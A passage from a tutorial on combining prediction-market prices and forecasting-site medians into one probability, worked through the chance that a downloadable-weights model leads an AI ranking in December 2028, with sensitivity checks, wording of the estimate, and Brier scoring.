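0.35 × 21.6 + 0.35 × 27.3 + 0.10 × 35 + 0.20 × 14 = 23.4 percent.

Either pool is reasonable here, because no price is near zero and the analyst isn't publishing other probabilities that have to add up with this one. The analyst uses the log-odds pool, but both pools give results that round to 23 percent.

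### Step 6: Vary the choices

Each row of the table changes one part of the calculation and keeps the rest the same. When a row drops a source, the remaining sources keep their relative weights.

| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.8% |
| Linear pool | 23.4% |
| Equal weights | 23.6% |
| Equal weights and linear pool | 24.5% |
| Two exchanges count as one source, with a third of the weight | 23.3% |
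| Site's weight doubled to 0.40, each exchange cut to 0.25 | 20.5% |
| No lockup correction | 23.5% |
| Outside return of 7 percent | 21.8% |
| Outside return of 10 percent | 20.7% |
| Without venue A | 23.5% |
| Without venue B | 20.6% |
| Without the play-money market | 21.7% |
| Without the forecasting site | 25.5% |
| Extremized with an exponent of 1.2 | 18.8% |
| Extremized with an exponent of 1.5 | 13.8% |

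Changing the pool or the weights moves the estimate by about two points at most, even though the sources range from 14 to 35 percent. The estimate is stable partly because the two exchanges have most of the weight and are in the middle of that range. The weights would matter much more if one exchange were at 14 percent and the other at 35.

Counting the exchanges as a single source hardly changes the estimate, because the play-money market and the site gain equal weight and move it in opposite directions. Doubling the site's weight to address the objection about distant questions has more effect, lowering the estimate by 2.3 points.

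A higher outside return always lowers the estimate here, because the prices are below 50 cents and every correction lowers such prices. At a 7 percent return, R is about 0.075 on venue A and 0.145 on venue B, and the centres fall to 19.9 and 26.0 percent. At 10 percent, they fall to 18.2 and 24.6 percent. The analyst can't observe the outside return that traders use for comparison, but even a 10 percent return changes the estimate by only 2.1 points.

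Extremizing has by far the largest effect. An exponent of 1.5 gives 13.8 percent, lower than any of the four sources' probabilities. If downloadable models had led comparable rankings only 10 percent of the time, extremizing the pooled log-odds away from 10 percent instead of 50 percent would give 32.5 percent. The example gives no evidence that one source has information the others lack, so the exponent stays at 1.

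The changes other than extremizing produce estimates from about 20 to 26 percent. This range doesn't account for any mistake that all four sources share, so it isn't a margin of error.

### Step 7: Write the statement

News reports sometimes give a range instead of a pooled figure. The Information, a technology news site, wrote that Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 percent chance of announcing AGI the following year. That range is clear enough because the gap is only four points, although it doesn't show which figure came from which exchange. A range of 14 to 35 percent would be much less useful, because readers couldn't see that the two exchanges are near the middle or that the extremes come from sites that don't use real money.

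A reader who needs one number could get this:

As of 1 December 2026, there is about a 23 percent chance that a model with downloadable weights will lead the ranking at noon UTC on 1 December 2028. This estimate combines prices from two exchanges and a play-money market with the median forecast on a forecasting site.

The statement rounds 22.8 to 23 percent because the sensitivity checks don't justify a decimal place. It also doesn't call 23 percent "the market's probability", since nobody can buy or sell at that price.

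To report the split, the analyst also has to look for its cause. Suppose the comments on the site and the play-money market show that people there disagree about whether Chinese laboratories will continue to publish the weights of their best models. The longer statement could then be:

As of 1 December 2026, there is about a 23 percent chance that a model with downloadable weights will lead the ranking at noon UTC on 1 December 2028. Two exchanges are at 22 and 27 percent after a correction for interest, a play-money market is at 35 percent, and a forecasting site is at 14 percent. Other reasonable ways of combining these figures give 20 to 26 percent. The sources seem to disagree about whether Chinese laboratories will keep publishing the weights of their best models. The estimate will probably rise to about 30 percent if the laboratories are still doing so at the end of 2027, and will probably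 fall to about 10 percent if they have stopped.

The conditional figures assume a 65 percent chance that the laboratories continue, since 0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 10 is 23.

A company that would invest only if the probability were above 25 percent needs the longer statement, because two sources are above that threshold and two are below it. A company with a threshold of 40 percent can use the shorter one.

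### What to record for scoring

The analyst can't score the estimate fairly in 2028 without a record from 2026. For each source, the record should contain:

- the full text of the resolution rules, saved on the day, because venues sometimes add clarifications
- the time, the best bid and ask, the money on offer and the age of the last trade, or for a forecasting site the number of forecasters and how many updated recently
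- the holding interest, the assumed outside return, and the centre and range after correction
- the weight and the reason for it

The analyst should also record the type of pool, the exponent, the unrounded estimate of 22.8 percent and the alternatives from step 6. If a source publishes an average of past trades instead of a quote, the analyst should note its time window. Bellwether prints the window next to each composite price because 31 percent from 50,000 trades in six hours is a very different claim from 31 percent from a stale price.

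The ranking named in the analyst's question decides the outcome on 1 December 2028, even if a venue cancels its contract or resolves it differently. If a downloadable model leads, the estimate's Brier score will be 0.596, and if not, it will be 0.052. The play-money market would do better in the first case, with 0.423, and the forecasting site in the second, with 0.020. A pooled estimate always lies between the highest and lowest source, so it can never have the best score on a single question, but it can have the best average score over many.

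That takes a long record. Suppose 22.8 percent is the true probability on a series of independent questions and the site always gives 14 percent. Using the same calculation as for ranking two venues, the analyst would need about 700 questions to show that the pooled estimate is better than the site's. Showing that it is better than the 24.5 percent from equal weights and a linear pool would take about 20,000. No record of AI questions will ever be long enough to settle that second comparison, so the analyst should pick a rule in advance and apply it to every question, instead of choosing among the rows of the sensitivity table each time.

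The longer statement's conditional figures imply a 65 percent chance that Chinese laboratories will still be publishing their best weights at the end of 2027. The analyst can score that forecast a year before the main question resolves based on the ranking.
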